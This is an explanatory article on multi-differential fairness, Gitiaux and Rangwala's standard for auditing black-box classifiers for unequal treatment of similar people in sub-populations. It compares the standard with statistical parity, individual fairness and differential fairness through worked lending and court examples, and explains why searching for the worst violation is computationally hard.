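# Multi-differential fairness: auditing a classifier for small groups treated differently despite similar features

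## Why equal rates between large groups can hide unequal treatment

A classifier can treat large groups, such as "all women" or "all black defendants", equally on average and still treat some of their members much worse than other people like them. Multi-differential fairness is a standard for testing whether a classifier gives different outcomes to people who differ in race, sex or another protected characteristic but are otherwise similar. It belongs to a branch of research on algorithmic discrimination that studies smaller groups within these large ones. Xavier Gitiaux and Huzefa Rangwala proposed it in *Multi-Differential Fairness Auditor for Black Box Classifiers* (March 2019), along with a tool, mdfa, that searches for the worst violation. A revised version, *mdfa* (2019), appeared that August at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence.

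In this field, a classifier is a rule or model that gives each person one of two outcomes, such as high risk or not high risk, or loan or no loan. A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that should not affect the outcome among similar people. Auditors who check a classifier for discrimination often cannot see how it works, because the firm that sells it may keep the formula secret. They then carry out a black-box audit, in which they judge the classifier from its outcomes.

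Black-box auditors differ in what they can see. In *Audit Me If You Can* (2026), the auditor can send new inputs to a large language model and read its scores but cannot inspect its parameters or training data. Gitiaux and Rangwala need only a file of cases that lists some features of each person, the sensitive attribute and the outcome. The features in the file, called audited features, need not be the ones the classifier used. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues allow for an auditor who does not know that some inputs exist, such as consumer data that a credit-scoring company has bought.

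### Aggregate parity and fairness gerrymandering

The simplest audit compares whole groups. A classifier has aggregate parity, which computer scientists usually call "statistical parity", if an outcome is about equally common among all women and all men, or among all black and all white people. Much of the appeal of this measure is that an auditor needs only two rates and no theory of who deserves what. American employment regulators use a rough version. They generally look for a group whose selection rate is below 80% of the rate for the most selected group, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025). A firm that hires 50% of its male applicants and 35% of its female applicants would fail this test, because the rate for women is only 70% of the rate for men.

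In a toy case from Kearns and colleagues, a population divides evenly by race (black or white) and by sex (man or woman), with the two independent, so black men, black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter. The classifier gives the good outcome to every black man and every white woman, and to nobody else. Half of all men get it, as do half of all women, half of all black people and half of all white people. An auditor who checks only sex or only race therefore finds equal rates, even though no black woman or white man gets the good outcome. Comparing error rates by sex alone or race alone would also miss the problem if the people who merit the good outcome are a random half of the population.

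Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, although the unfairness in a classifier can also be accidental. They found similar violations when they applied standard learning methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), classifiers corrected by common methods, such as reweighting the training data, often pass fairness checks on single attributes but still fail on combinations of them.

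Parity can also hold while the classifier picks the wrong people within one group. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes an employer that selects from two groups at equal rates but picks unqualified members of the minority, to justify not choosing from that minority in future. In another example, an advertiser shows an offer to equal shares of two groups, but chooses likely buyers in one and people with almost no interest in the other.

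### Individual fairness and the missing measure of similarity

Dwork and colleagues' own remedy drops group averages and works with pairs of people. Individual fairness is the principle that similar people should receive similar treatment. To make it exact, they assume a function d that gives the distance between any two people for the task at hand, with 0 for people who are alike in every way that matters. They also let the classifier use chance, so that M(x) stands for the probabilities of the outcomes that person x faces. The condition is then

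D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y,

where D measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. With two outcomes and the most common choice of D, this is a cap on the difference in people's chances: two loan applicants at distance 0.1 may differ by at most ten percentage points in their probability of getting the loan. Individual fairness does not guarantee aggregate parity. Dwork and colleagues prove that it does so only when the two groups lie close together under d, which roughly means that their members have the same mix of relevant traits.

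Individual fairness is hard to apply because someone has to supply d and justify it. Dwork and colleagues call justifying access to d "one of the most challenging aspects" of their framework, and they imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organisation proposing it. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum point out in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) that it may be impossible to write d down for a large population. Ten thousand people make about 50 million pairs. Choosing d can also be difficult for a small group. In an example from *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), a company has two jobs and three applicants. The first applicant has a bachelor's degree and a year of experience, and the second has a master's degree and a year of experience. Before the company can apply individual fairness, it has to decide whether the first applicant is closer to the second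 or the third, and by how much.

People only partly agree on which defendants a risk assessment should treat similarly. In *Elicited Adaptation*, Shah (2026) asked ten annotators to judge this for 500 pairs of criminal defendants from a black population and 500 from a white one, using profiles that left out race. Agreement was 0.55 for one population and 0.51 for the other, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. It was lower, about 0.4, when sixty respondents judged how large a gap in risk scores was acceptable between similar defendants.

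In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025) took 14 pairs of real Maryland defendants whom a similarity function rated as very close. A model had called one defendant in each pair low-risk and the other high-risk, and the researchers asked 234 people whether the difference was fair. Among participants who saw only criminal history, 54% of the ratings were "fair". Showing race, sex or age as well made no statistically significant difference. The similarity function may have been poor, or many people may not mind similar defendants getting opposite labels; the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Nguyen and colleagues also report that no American statute or regulation has yet turned individual fairness into a working rule. Researchers are still trying to learn a similarity metric from people's answers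 to comparison questions, and *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) calls deriving one from observed data alone mathematically ill-posed.

### Auditing sub-populations

Kearns and colleagues propose a middle course. The auditor still compares rates, which anyone with the data can measure, but does so across a very large number of smaller groups instead of two or three big ones. This requires no metric, and a good result for one group is much less likely to hide a bad result for another.

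However, the auditor cannot demand equal rates in every possible group, because any classifier that makes mistakes is "unfair" to the set of people it got wrong. An auditor who could define groups after seeing the results would always find such a set. So the auditor first chooses a family of fairly simple rules for picking people out, such as "under 25 with no previous convictions", and examines only the groups those rules define. Rules that can include or ignore each of 18 yes-or-no attributes still define 262,144 groups, and searching richer families becomes a hard computational problem.

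### Intersectional and like-for-like comparisons

Asking whether black women fare worse than the population as a whole requires a different comparison from asking whether being a woman changes the outcome among people who are alike in other respects. The two questions are easy to confuse, and people writing about fairness often do.

In an intersectional comparison, the auditor builds groups from the sensitive attributes. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) gives white women older than 60 as an example of such a group. The auditor then compares the group's rate with the rate for everybody, as Kearns and colleagues do. Multi-differential fairness uses a like-for-like comparison, in which the auditor builds groups from other features, such as income or criminal record, and compares people in each group who have the sensitive attribute with those who do not.

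An invented lender shows why the difference matters. Half of its applicants are women, and half of each sex have a long credit history.

| Applicants | Women approved | Men approved |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 40% | 80% |
| Long credit history | 80% | 40% |
| All | 60% | 60% |

The lender approves men and women at exactly the same overall rate. But among people with a short history, women are half as likely as men to get a loan, and the reverse is true among people with a long history. An audit that compares men and women with similar features would report the difference in both history groups.

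A second lender approves 80% of applicants with a long credit history and 20% of those with a short one, regardless of sex, but 75% of the men have a long history and only 25% of the women do. Overall, it approves 65% of men and 35% of women, far outside the 80% guideline. A like-for-like audit on credit history finds no unequal treatment, because women and men with the same history have the same chance of approval. It is reasonable to ask whether a lender should rely so heavily on credit history, but this kind of audit does not address that question.

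Sometimes both comparisons reveal the same fault. In the toy case of black men and white women, an auditor could treat sex as the sensitive attribute and race as one of the audited features. Among black people, every man and no woman gets the good outcome, so the auditor would find the violation. If the audited features included only income, for example, and income were unrelated to race, the auditor would see men and women doing equally well at every income and miss the violation.

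Like-for-like audits also apply to rankings. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes Condor, a method that measures how much a ranking still depends on protected attributes after the auditor has accounted for features relevant to the task.

Gitiaux and Rangwala's standard needs no explicit similarity metric, which they count as a strength, but the auditor still has to judge who is similar when choosing which features to include. They discuss the example of a lender that uses postcodes, which correlate with race. An auditor may decide that where people live should not affect whether they count as similar borrowers, and leave the postcode out. If the lender marks down applicants from mostly black districts, this audit can show black applicants doing worse than white applicants with the same finances. Including the postcode would limit the comparison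 to neighbours, and the disparity may disappear. The disagreements that Shah and Nguyen and colleagues found among ordinary people are therefore relevant to this kind of audit too, though less directly.

### Contesting a decision

In American law, disparate treatment is intentional harm to someone on the basis of race, sex or another protected characteristic. Disparate impact is disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group from a policy that seems neutral, regardless of intent.

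Gitiaux and Rangwala study disparate treatment in a statistical sense that leaves intent aside. Earlier technical work focused on whether developers trained a classifier directly on the sensitive attribute, which an outsider with no knowledge of the inputs cannot check. Gitiaux and Rangwala look at whether outcomes differ between similar people. They describe this as "only an associational and not a causal notion". If black and white defendants with the same audited features get different scores, the cause may be race, or it may be another input that the auditor never saw.

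The legal distinction currently matters in practice in the United States. A 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported in July that the department would no longer treat school policies with unequal effects as discriminatory unless the discrimination was intentional. In October, Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the federal employment regulator was close to dropping its guidelines for employers. The Congressional Research Service notes that private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under some statutes, but federal enforcement now relies more on disparate treatment, which requires a plaintiff to show intent. A statistical audit can at most support an inference of intent.

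Gitiaux and Rangwala nonetheless had such disputes in mind. They saw two obstacles for a person who suspects a classifier of discrimination. Many of the tools are proprietary, and American case law, as they read *Loomis v. Wisconsin* (2016), requires the person to prove that an irrelevant characteristic affected the result. They hoped mdfa would help by identifying the sub-population with the most unequal treatment. When they applied it to COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk of reoffending, that group consisted of defendants with little criminal history. A black defendant in that group could cite the finding when challenging a high score, and a judge who knew of it could give the score less weight. The vendor could reply that the defendants differ in some feature the auditor left out.

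## The definition, and what a ratio measures

Multi-differential fairness starts from an ideal that nobody can check directly. Imagine people whose audited features are identical and who differ only in the sensitive attribute. Write x for those features, S for the sensitive attribute and Y for the outcome. For Gitiaux and Rangwala, a classifier has individual differential fairness if, for every x, every value s of the attribute and both outcomes y,

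e^−δ ≤ Pr[Y = y | S = s, x] / Pr[Y = y | S ≠ s, x] ≤ e^δ.

The fraction is the rate of an outcome among people with the attribute, divided by the rate among people who lack it but have the same features. Delta (δ) is the tolerance, and e is about 2.718. At a delta of zero, the two rates must be equal. A delta of 0.22 allows one rate to be 1.25 times the other, and a delta of 1.10 allows it to be three times the other. The limits are powers of e, so a ratio of 3 and a ratio of one third, whose natural logarithms are 1.10 and −1.10, count as equally bad.

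Unlike the individual fairness of Dwork and colleagues, this condition compares only exact matches. It would let a lender approve everyone who earns $40,000 and refuse everyone who earns $39,999, as long as it treated men and women with the same income alike.

Relying on exact matches also makes the condition impossible to check. Twenty yes-or-no features define 1,048,576 profiles. If 4,000 people fell at random across them, about eight pairs would share a profile, and only about four of those pairs would include one person with S and one without. Adding one finely measured feature, such as income, would probably leave no pairs. Even a matched pair gives the auditor only one outcome for each person, which is not enough to estimate two rates.

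### From identical people to sub-populations

Gitiaux and Rangwala therefore compare people within sub-populations. The auditor fixes a collection of them in advance, each picked out by a rule on the audited features. A classifier is multi-differentially fair at a given delta if, for every sub-population G in the collection, every s and both outcomes,

e^−δ ≤ Pr[Y = y | S = s, G] / Pr[Y = y | S ≠ s, G] ≤ e^δ.

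The only change is that G replaces x. The fraction is now the treatment ratio, which the auditor can estimate from an ordinary file of cases.

Suppose a court's risk tool flags some of 4,000 defendants as high risk. Half of the defendants have S, and G is the 400 with no previous convictions.

| Defendants | Flagged, with S | Flagged, without S | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-population G | 60 of 200 (30%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 3 |
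| Everyone else | 360 of 1,800 (20%) | 360 of 1,800 (20%) | 1 |
| All | 420 of 2,000 (21%) | 380 of 2,000 (19%) | 1.11 |

Across all defendants, the ratio is 0.21/0.19, or about 1.11, which few people would find alarming. In G the ratio is 3, and its logarithm is about 1.10, so the tool satisfies the definition only if delta is at least 1.10. For the good outcome, 70% of people with S in G escape a flag, against 90% of the rest, which gives a ratio of 0.78 and a logarithm of −0.25. The definition covers both outcomes, so the minimum delta depends on the logarithm farther from zero. The worst-case violation is the largest log ratio over all permitted sub-populations.

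A richer collection of sub-populations makes for a stronger guarantee, but the auditor has only a sample and cannot measure rates in very small groups. Alpha sets the limit. To qualify, a sub-population must satisfy

Pr[Y = y and x in G] ≥ α for both outcomes.

Without such a limit, an auditor could pick a group in which the tool flagged only one person, who happened to have S. The flag rate for people without S would be zero and the ratio infinite.

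Alpha is the minimum share of the population that must be both in the group and flagged, and also the minimum share that must be in the group and not flagged. It is not a minimum group size. In the example, 80 of the 4,000 defendants are in G and flagged (0.02), and 320 are in G and not flagged (0.08), so G qualifies only if alpha is 0.02 or less. With alpha at 0.02, a group with a 20% flag rate must contain at least a tenth of the population. If the tool flagged only 2% of defendants in every group, only the whole population would qualify. Alpha counts flagged people with and without S together, so a qualifying group can still have an infinite ratio. If all 80 flagged defendants in G had S, G would still qualify, and the infinite ratio would reflect a very large disparity.

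The definition also assumes common support, which means that a person with any given set of audited features must have some chance of having S and some chance of not having it. If one of the features were attendance at a women's college, the auditor would have almost no men to compare with the women who attended. In *mdfa*, the published version, Gitiaux and Rangwala give this assumption as a second reason for leaving out small geographical areas. An area may be so closely tied to race that the auditor has nobody of another race to compare its residents with, whether or not the auditor thinks location should matter.

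### What an outcome reveals about the sensitive attribute

The form of the condition comes from differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics without exposing the people in the data. It requires that one person's record change the probability of any published result by no more than a fixed factor, again written as a power of e. Someone who reads the result then learns little about whether that person was in the data. Multi-differential fairness protects the sensitive attribute S instead, so an observer who already knows a person's audited features should learn little more about S from the outcome.

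In G, half of the people have S, so an observer who knows only that someone belongs to G would put the chance that the person has S at 50%. Of the 80 people the tool flags in G, 60 have S, so a flag raises the chance to 75%. The odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, and this factor of 3 is the treatment ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the outcome are the odds before it multiplied by the treatment ratio, for any sub-population.

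The definition allows the features to reveal a great deal about S. Suppose the lender approves most applicants with long credit histories, most of whom are men. An approval suggests that the applicant is a man, but an observer who already knows the credit history learns nothing more about the applicant's sex from the approval.

*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) proposes a related standard based on ratios and uses randomised response, a survey method, as a yardstick for how much a ratio discloses. A respondent facing a sensitive yes-or-no question tosses a coin and tells the truth if it lands heads. On tails, the respondent tosses again and answers yes or no according to the second toss. People whose true answer is yes say yes 75% of the time, and people whose true answer is no say yes 25% of the time, which gives a ratio of 3. At that ratio, a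 flag in G reveals as much about S as a "yes" reveals about the respondent's true answer. The paper places this just outside the range that privacy researchers usually consider strong protection, which ends where the ratio's natural logarithm is about 1. The absence of a flag reveals less, lowering the chance that the person has S only from 50% to about 44%.

In *mdfa*, Gitiaux and Rangwala call their fairness condition equivalent to a limit on how far the outcome can shift the probability of S. In the earlier March version, they correctly claimed only that fairness bounds this shift. The exact equivalent is a limit on the shift in the odds of S. A flag in G multiplies the probability of having S by 1.5 and the probability of not having it by 0.5. The larger logarithm, ignoring the sign, is 0.69, so an auditor who limited only these shifts would pass the tool at a delta of 0.69, although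 the treatment ratio requires 1.10.

Differential privacy usually requires adding random noise to results. For fairness, Foulds and colleagues suggest changing the classifier itself instead, because noise would obscure useful information. A deterministic classifier can still meet a limit on ratios, because the rates come from differences among the people it classifies.

### Gamma and size-weighted differences

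The treatment ratio leaves out how many people a violation affects. Gamma brings that in. When people with and without S have the same distribution of audited features, Gitiaux and Rangwala define a violation of size gamma by

Pr[G, Y = y] × (Pr[S = s | G, Y = y] − 1/2) ≥ γ.

For flags in G, the left side is 0.02 × (0.75 − 0.5), or 0.005. The 0.5 is the share of G that has S, so an even-handed tool would give people with S about half of the 80 flags, or 40. They received 60, and the extra 20 are 0.005 of the 4,000 defendants. The sub-population, the outcome "flagged" and the attribute S together form an unfairness certificate at that gamma.

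Gamma is a difference weighted by group size. In a balanced group, it equals the group's share of the population times the gap between the two rates, divided by four, which gives 0.1 × 0.2 / 4 = 0.005 in the example. It is the same for both outcomes, because 180 of the 320 people in G without a flag lack S, which is again 20 more than half. It is also 0.005 for the whole population, where people with S received 420 of the 800 flags. Gamma therefore cannot distinguish a threefold disparity among 400 people from an 11% disparity among 4,000, so mdfa needs an extra step to find the worst-treated group.

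Kearns and colleagues build their audit on a similar quantity. In statistical parity subgroup fairness, every group g that the auditor examines must satisfy

Pr[g] × |Pr[Y = 1] − Pr[Y = 1 | g]| ≤ γ,

where this gamma is their own tolerance and Y = 1 stands here for a flag. The first term is the group's share of the population. The second is the distance between the group's rate and the rate for everybody, which is 20% in the example. For the 200 people in G who have S, the product is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.005. For all 2,000 people with S it is 0.5 × 0.01, which is 0.005 again. For G as a whole it is zero, because the tool flags 80 of its 400 members, exactly the general rate. An auditor using this measure would miss the problem in G unless the rules for forming groups could combine S with criminal record.

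*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* interprets the weighted gap as the difference between how often group membership and the outcome occur together and how often they would if they were unrelated. With no relationship between them, the 200 people with S in G would have received 40 flags instead of 60, so the gap is 20 people out of 4,000.

Kearns and colleagues argue that an auditor working from a sample has to tolerate both small groups and small gaps. Their single limit does both, but it protects minorities weakly. In a toy case from Foulds and colleagues, a classifier gives the good outcome to 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If the minority is half of the population, its weighted gap is 0.175. If it is 1% of the population, the gap is about 0.007, although the classifier treats each of its members just as badly. The ratio of the two rates is 8 in both cases.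 *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) also objects that small groups may go unprotected even though they are often the disadvantaged ones.

Foulds and colleagues accept the weighted measure as a valid notion of fairness and compare it to total utilitarianism, the view that the best policy produces the greatest sum of welfare. On that view, it can be right to help a large group a little at the expense of a small one. Someone deciding which of two classifiers to withdraw might well want to know which one wrongs more people, but the ratio is more useful to a defendant in G.

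### Comparing intersections

Differential fairness, Foulds and colleagues' standard, uses almost the same formula as multi-differential fairness but compares different groups. It requires the ratio of outcome rates between any two combinations of sensitive attributes, such as black women and white men, to lie between e^−ε and e^ε. In the court example, S is the only sensitive attribute, so there are only two groups. Their rates are 21% and 19%, giving an ε of 0.10, which does not reflect the threefold disparity in G.

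Differential fairness is better suited to finding disadvantages that build up across attributes. Foulds and colleagues applied it to American census data from 1994, where the outcome is an income above $50,000. Epsilon was 1.03 for sex and 0.93 for race, but 1.76 for the two combined and 2.14 with nationality added, which means the largest ratio between two groups was about 8.5. These figures describe inequality in the income data, before anyone trains a classifier on it.

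The two standards also handle attributes with several values differently. Suppose a tool flags 10%, 20% and 30% of three equally large racial groups. Foulds and colleagues would compare the highest rate with the lowest, for a ratio of 3. Gitiaux and Rangwala compare each group with everyone else, so the largest disparity is between the 10% group and the 25% average of the other two, a ratio of 2.5. The middle group appears to receive equal treatment because its 20% rate matches the average of the other two.

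Part of the disagreement is moral. Gitiaux and Rangwala want to separate a classifier's discrimination from social biases already in the data, so they compare people with similar features. Foulds and colleagues argue that differences in measured merit or risk are often products of racism, poverty and other disadvantages, and that a fairness standard should correct them. The lender that approves 65% of men and 35% of women solely because of their credit histories has an epsilon of 0.62 under differential fairness, but a delta of zero in a multi-differential audit on credit history. Foulds and colleagues also offer a variant that allows for legitimate explanations, such as students' choice of department in university admissions, so the practical dispute is often about which explanations are legitimate.

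### Ratios in law and for rare outcomes

American employment law used ratios long before computer scientists did. The four-fifths rule, an 80% guideline for hiring, comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (2023) presents differential fairness as an extension of this rule that replaces the fixed threshold with a sliding scale. On the logarithmic scale, four-fifths corresponds to a delta of 0.22. If the court tool were a hiring test and a flag meant rejection, it would pass overall, with a ratio of 0.79/0.81, or 0.98, but fail in G, with a ratio of 0.78.

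New York City also uses ratios in its Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. Employers that screen candidates with certain automated tools must publish a summary of an independent audit. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two, dividing the category's selection rate by that of the most selected category. The city does not set a minimum acceptable ratio. Like the comparisons of Foulds and colleagues, the required ratios compare whole groups rather than, for example, men and women with similar qualifications.

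The federal rule may soon lose its official standing. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the employment regulator's reading of disparate-impact law, including the Uniform Guidelines, was unconstitutional. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the regulator planned to withdraw its interpretive guidelines in November, effective January 2027. Other agencies could continue to apply them. A separate proposal matters more for auditors because it would end employers' duty under the guidelines to keep the records on race, sex and ethnicity that are needed to calculate any ratio.

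Besides having legal precedent, ratios expose harm when a bad outcome is rare. Suppose a fraud detector freezes the accounts of 3% of customers with S and 1% of the rest. The gap is two percentage points, the same as between 52% and 50%, but customers with S are three times as likely to lose access to their money. The four-fifths rule would miss this because it compares rates of the favourable outcome, and 97% divided by 99% is 0.98. The multi-differential definition catches it by testing both outcomes.

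The same sensitivity makes ratios unstable. If the court tool flagged three of the 200 people with S in G and one of the 200 without, the treatment ratio would still be 3. One more flag in the second group would halve it to 1.5, whereas in the original example one more flag would lower it only to 2.86. The auditor can exclude such cases by setting alpha above 0.001, but this also excludes some small groups that the tool may really be mistreating. Sampling error is still a problem for groups that qualify.

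Foulds and colleagues handle small counts by smoothing, or adding a constant to each count before calculating the rates. With a constant of 1, a group of three people in which nobody has the outcome gets an estimated rate of 1/5 instead of zero. This keeps the ratio finite, but its value depends partly on the constant. With many sensitive attributes, most combinations contain very few people, and *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* criticises differential fairness on the ground that the constant then determines its value.

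A single ratio also doesn't show how many people are affected. A threefold disparity could affect 200 people or 200,000. Molina and Loiseau's proposal, summarised in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), sets a threshold for discrimination and limits the expected number of people who face more than that. To give people enough information to contest a decision, the auditor would only need to publish the ratio with both rates and the number of people each rate is based on.

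Finally, a developer can improve a ratio without helping anyone. If the court tool flagged 40 more people without S in G, the rates for people in G with and without S would both be 30%, and the treatment ratio would be 1. The tool would do worse on Kearns and colleagues' measure if G were among the groups examined. It would flag 30% of G against 21% of all defendants, and the weighted gap for G would rise from zero to 0.009.

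### Why the groups must be balanced

People in the same sub-population can still differ in ways that explain their outcomes. Suppose the audited features include age as well as criminal record. Of the 200 people in G with S, 150 are under 25, but of the 200 without S, only 50 are. The court tool flags 40% of the under-25s and nobody older, regardless of S. It flags 60 people with S and 20 without, as in the example. The treatment ratio is 3 even though people of the same age with the same record are equally likely to be flagged.

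Taken literally, the sub-population condition would fail a tool that perfectly meets the individual condition. Adding the narrower group "under 25 with no previous convictions" to the collection would not change this. The ratio for that group is 1, but every sub-population in the collection has to pass, and G still fails.

The problem disappears if the audited features have the same distribution among people with S and people without it. Both rates in G are then averages over the same mix of profiles, and if no single profile has a ratio above e^δ, the ratio of the averages cannot exceed e^δ either. In the age example, the auditor could reweight the people with S so that a quarter of them count as under 25, as in the other group. Their flag rate would fall to 10% and the treatment ratio to 1. *mdfa* therefore limits the guarantee to balanced groups, and the tool estimates suitable weights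 from the data.

Even with balance, the sub-population condition is weaker than the individual one, because opposite violations can cancel out within a sub-population. This happened with the lender that favoured men with short credit histories and women with long ones. The auditor would find these violations only if the collection also included the two history groups separately.

Without balance, a ratio can indicate that the wrong group is disadvantaged. Foulds and colleagues adapt well-known medical figures into admissions data for an imaginary university. Among applicants of race 1, the university admits 81 of 87 people of gender A (93%) and 234 of 270 of gender B (87%). Among applicants of race 2, it admits 192 of 263 of gender A (73%) and 55 of 80 of gender B (69%). Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race, but overall the university admits 78% of gender A and 83% of gender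 B, because most gender B applicants belong to the race with the higher admission rate. An auditor who treated all 700 applicants as one sub-population, without balancing them by race, would conclude that the university disadvantaged gender A.

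## Theory: why searching over sub-populations is hard

An auditor who suspects that a classifier mistreats one group can check quickly by counting outcomes among the group's members with and without S. Auditing for multi-differential fairness is a much larger task because the classifier has to pass in every sub-population in the collection, and the auditor usually doesn't know where to look.

The obvious method, checking every sub-population in turn, becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Suppose each sub-population is defined by a rule that, for each yes-or-no feature, requires a yes, requires a no or ignores the feature. Each added feature then triples the number of rules. Twenty features give about 3.5 billion rules, which a computer checking a million a second would finish in just under an hour. Thirty features would take six and a half years, and 40 would take about 385,000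 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about six more features in the same time.

The amount of data required is a smaller obstacle. Kearns and colleagues point out that the number of cases needed to estimate all the rates grows only in proportion to the number of features, even though the number of groups grows exponentially.

Ignoring small groups sometimes shortens the search. If 40 features were unrelated and each split the population in half, a rule with four conditions would pick out only a sixteenth of the people. An auditor interested in groups of at least a tenth of the population could stop at three conditions and check about 82,000 rules. But many real features are lopsided. Suppose 99% of defendants have a "no" on each of 40 features, such as convictions for particular rare offences. Then at least 60% have a "no" on all of them. There are more than a trillion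 ways to require a "no" on some of these features and ignore the rest, and the auditor couldn't exclude any of them for being too small, because each picks out at least 60% of defendants.

When features are numerical, auditors often use halfspaces to define groups. A halfspace is the set of people whose weighted sum of features exceeds a threshold, much like a credit score above a cut-off. There are infinitely many halfspaces because the weights can take any value. Many of them pick out the same people in a given dataset, but halfspaces on ten numerical features can still divide 4,000 people in more than 10^29 different ways.

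Courts have also worried about the number of possible groups. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, recall *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, in which five Black women challenged the company's seniority system. The court would not let them sue specifically on behalf of Black women, and the judge was concerned that protected classes would multiply. Computer scientists worry about running time, so they look for a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features. Checking every rule does not meet that standard, so the auditor needs a way to find an unfairly treated group without checking all the others.

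### An audit as a prediction problem

A similar search problem, agnostic learning, has long been studied in machine learning. The aim is to find the rule in a given class that best predicts a set of labels, even if no rule in the class fits them perfectly. The imperfect fit makes the problem hard. Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, note that when some halfspace fits every label, finding a good approximation to it is computationally easy.

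Gitiaux and Rangwala turn the search for an unfairness certificate into an agnostic learning problem through their choice of labels. They code S as +1 for people with the sensitive attribute and −1 for the rest, and Y as +1 for people with the outcome (here, being flagged) and −1 for the rest. The product SY is +1 for people with the attribute who were flagged and people without it who were not, and −1 for everyone else. The auditor labels each person with SY and uses a learning algorithm to predict that label from the audited features alone. The algorithm returns a rule c, which is +1 for people inside a sub-population and −1 for people outside it.

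Their Lemma 3.1 applies to balanced data. Some permitted sub-population then has a violation of at least gamma, with too many flags going to people with S, exactly when some permitted rule c satisfies

Pr[c = SY] ≥ 1 − ρ + 4γ, where ρ = Pr[S = Y].

To see why, start with a rule that selects nobody. It is −1 for everyone, so it agrees with SY only where S and Y differ, which happens with probability 1 − ρ. Now let the rule select a sub-population G. It gains agreement for every member of G whose SY is +1 and loses it for every member whose SY is −1, so

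Pr[c = SY] = 1 − ρ + Pr[G, SY = +1] − Pr[G, SY = −1].

Among the flagged members of G, the gain is the number of people with S and the loss is the number without S. By the definition of γ, the gain exceeds the loss by 2γ as a share of the population. The unflagged members add another 2γ, for a total of 4γ, because balance means that G contains equal numbers of people with and without S. A surplus of people with S among the flagged therefore requires an equal surplus of people without S among the unflagged.

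The court example, with its 4,000 defendants and its threefold disparity in G, gives these counts:

| Defendants | SY = +1 | SY = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-population G | 60 + 180 = 240 | 140 + 20 = 160 |
| Everyone else | 360 + 1,440 = 1,800 | 1,440 + 360 = 1,800 |
| All | 2,040 | 1,960 |

Here ρ is 2,040/4,000, or 0.51, and a rule that selects nobody agrees with SY 49% of the time. The rule that selects G agrees with SY for 240 people inside G and 1,800 outside it, or 51% of the 4,000. The lemma gives the same figure, because gamma is 0.005 and 0.49 + 4 × 0.005 = 0.51.

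A threefold disparity therefore raises accuracy by only two percentage points. Even if the tool flagged everyone in G with S and nobody in G without it, the gain would be ten points, because G is a tenth of the population. A model that is right 51% of the time would be worthless in most uses of machine learning, but here it can be evidence of serious mistreatment. A rule that selects everybody also scores 51%, because gamma is the same for the whole population as for G.

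To look for groups in which people with S receive too few flags, the auditor reverses every label and repeats the search. Both searches need balance. Suppose a tool flags 20% of people regardless of S, and a group contains 300 people with S and 100 without. Then 140 people in the group have an SY of +1 and 260 have −1. With the labels reversed, selecting this group would raise agreement by 120 people, compared with 80 for the real violation in G, even though the tool treats the group's members alike.

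### Disguising a prediction problem as an audit

Lemma 3.1 shows how to build a good auditor from a good agnostic learning algorithm. This alone doesn't show that auditing is hard, because there might be an easier way to do it. In Theorem 3.2, Gitiaux and Rangwala rule this out for gamma by converting any agnostic learning problem into an audit.

Suppose a researcher has the medical features of 1,000 patients, half of whom have a disease, and wants the rule that best predicts who has it. Label sick patients +1 and healthy patients −1. The researcher tosses a fair coin for each patient and sets S to +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The researcher then builds a classifier whose outcome is S times the label, so it flags sick patients who got heads and healthy patients who got tails. The auditor sees the medical features, S and the flags, but not the labels.

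To search for a violation, the auditor multiplies the outcome by S. Since S × S is always 1, the product is the original disease label. The rule that best predicts this label gives the largest gamma, so an auditor who finds the group with the largest gamma has also solved the medical problem. Suppose the best rule selects 350 sick patients and 150 healthy ones, which makes it correct for 70% of all 1,000. Among the 500 it selects, the classifier flags about 70% of those with heads and 30% of those with tails. The treatment ratio is about 2.3, and gamma is 0.5 × 0.4 / 4, or 0.05.

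The coin tosses are independent of the features, so they also balance the data. The argument still works if the audit is imperfect. If the auditor's certificate is 0.01 below the best possible gamma, the matching medical rule is four percentage points below the best possible accuracy.

Creating this disguise takes one coin toss and one multiplication per person. A fast auditor that worked for every classifier would therefore also be a fast agnostic learning algorithm for the same class of rules. Gitiaux and Rangwala note that agnostic learning is NP-hard for many classes, meaning that a fast method for it would also solve a large family of difficult problems in scheduling, routing and logic. They conclude that computation limits how small and intricate the audited sub-populations can be.

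Theorem 3.2 is formally stated in terms of samples rather than computing steps. The conclusion about running time follows because the disguise takes little computation. The theorem also concerns gamma rather than delta, so it does not directly show how hard it is to find the sub-population with the largest treatment ratio, which is the ultimate goal of mdfa.

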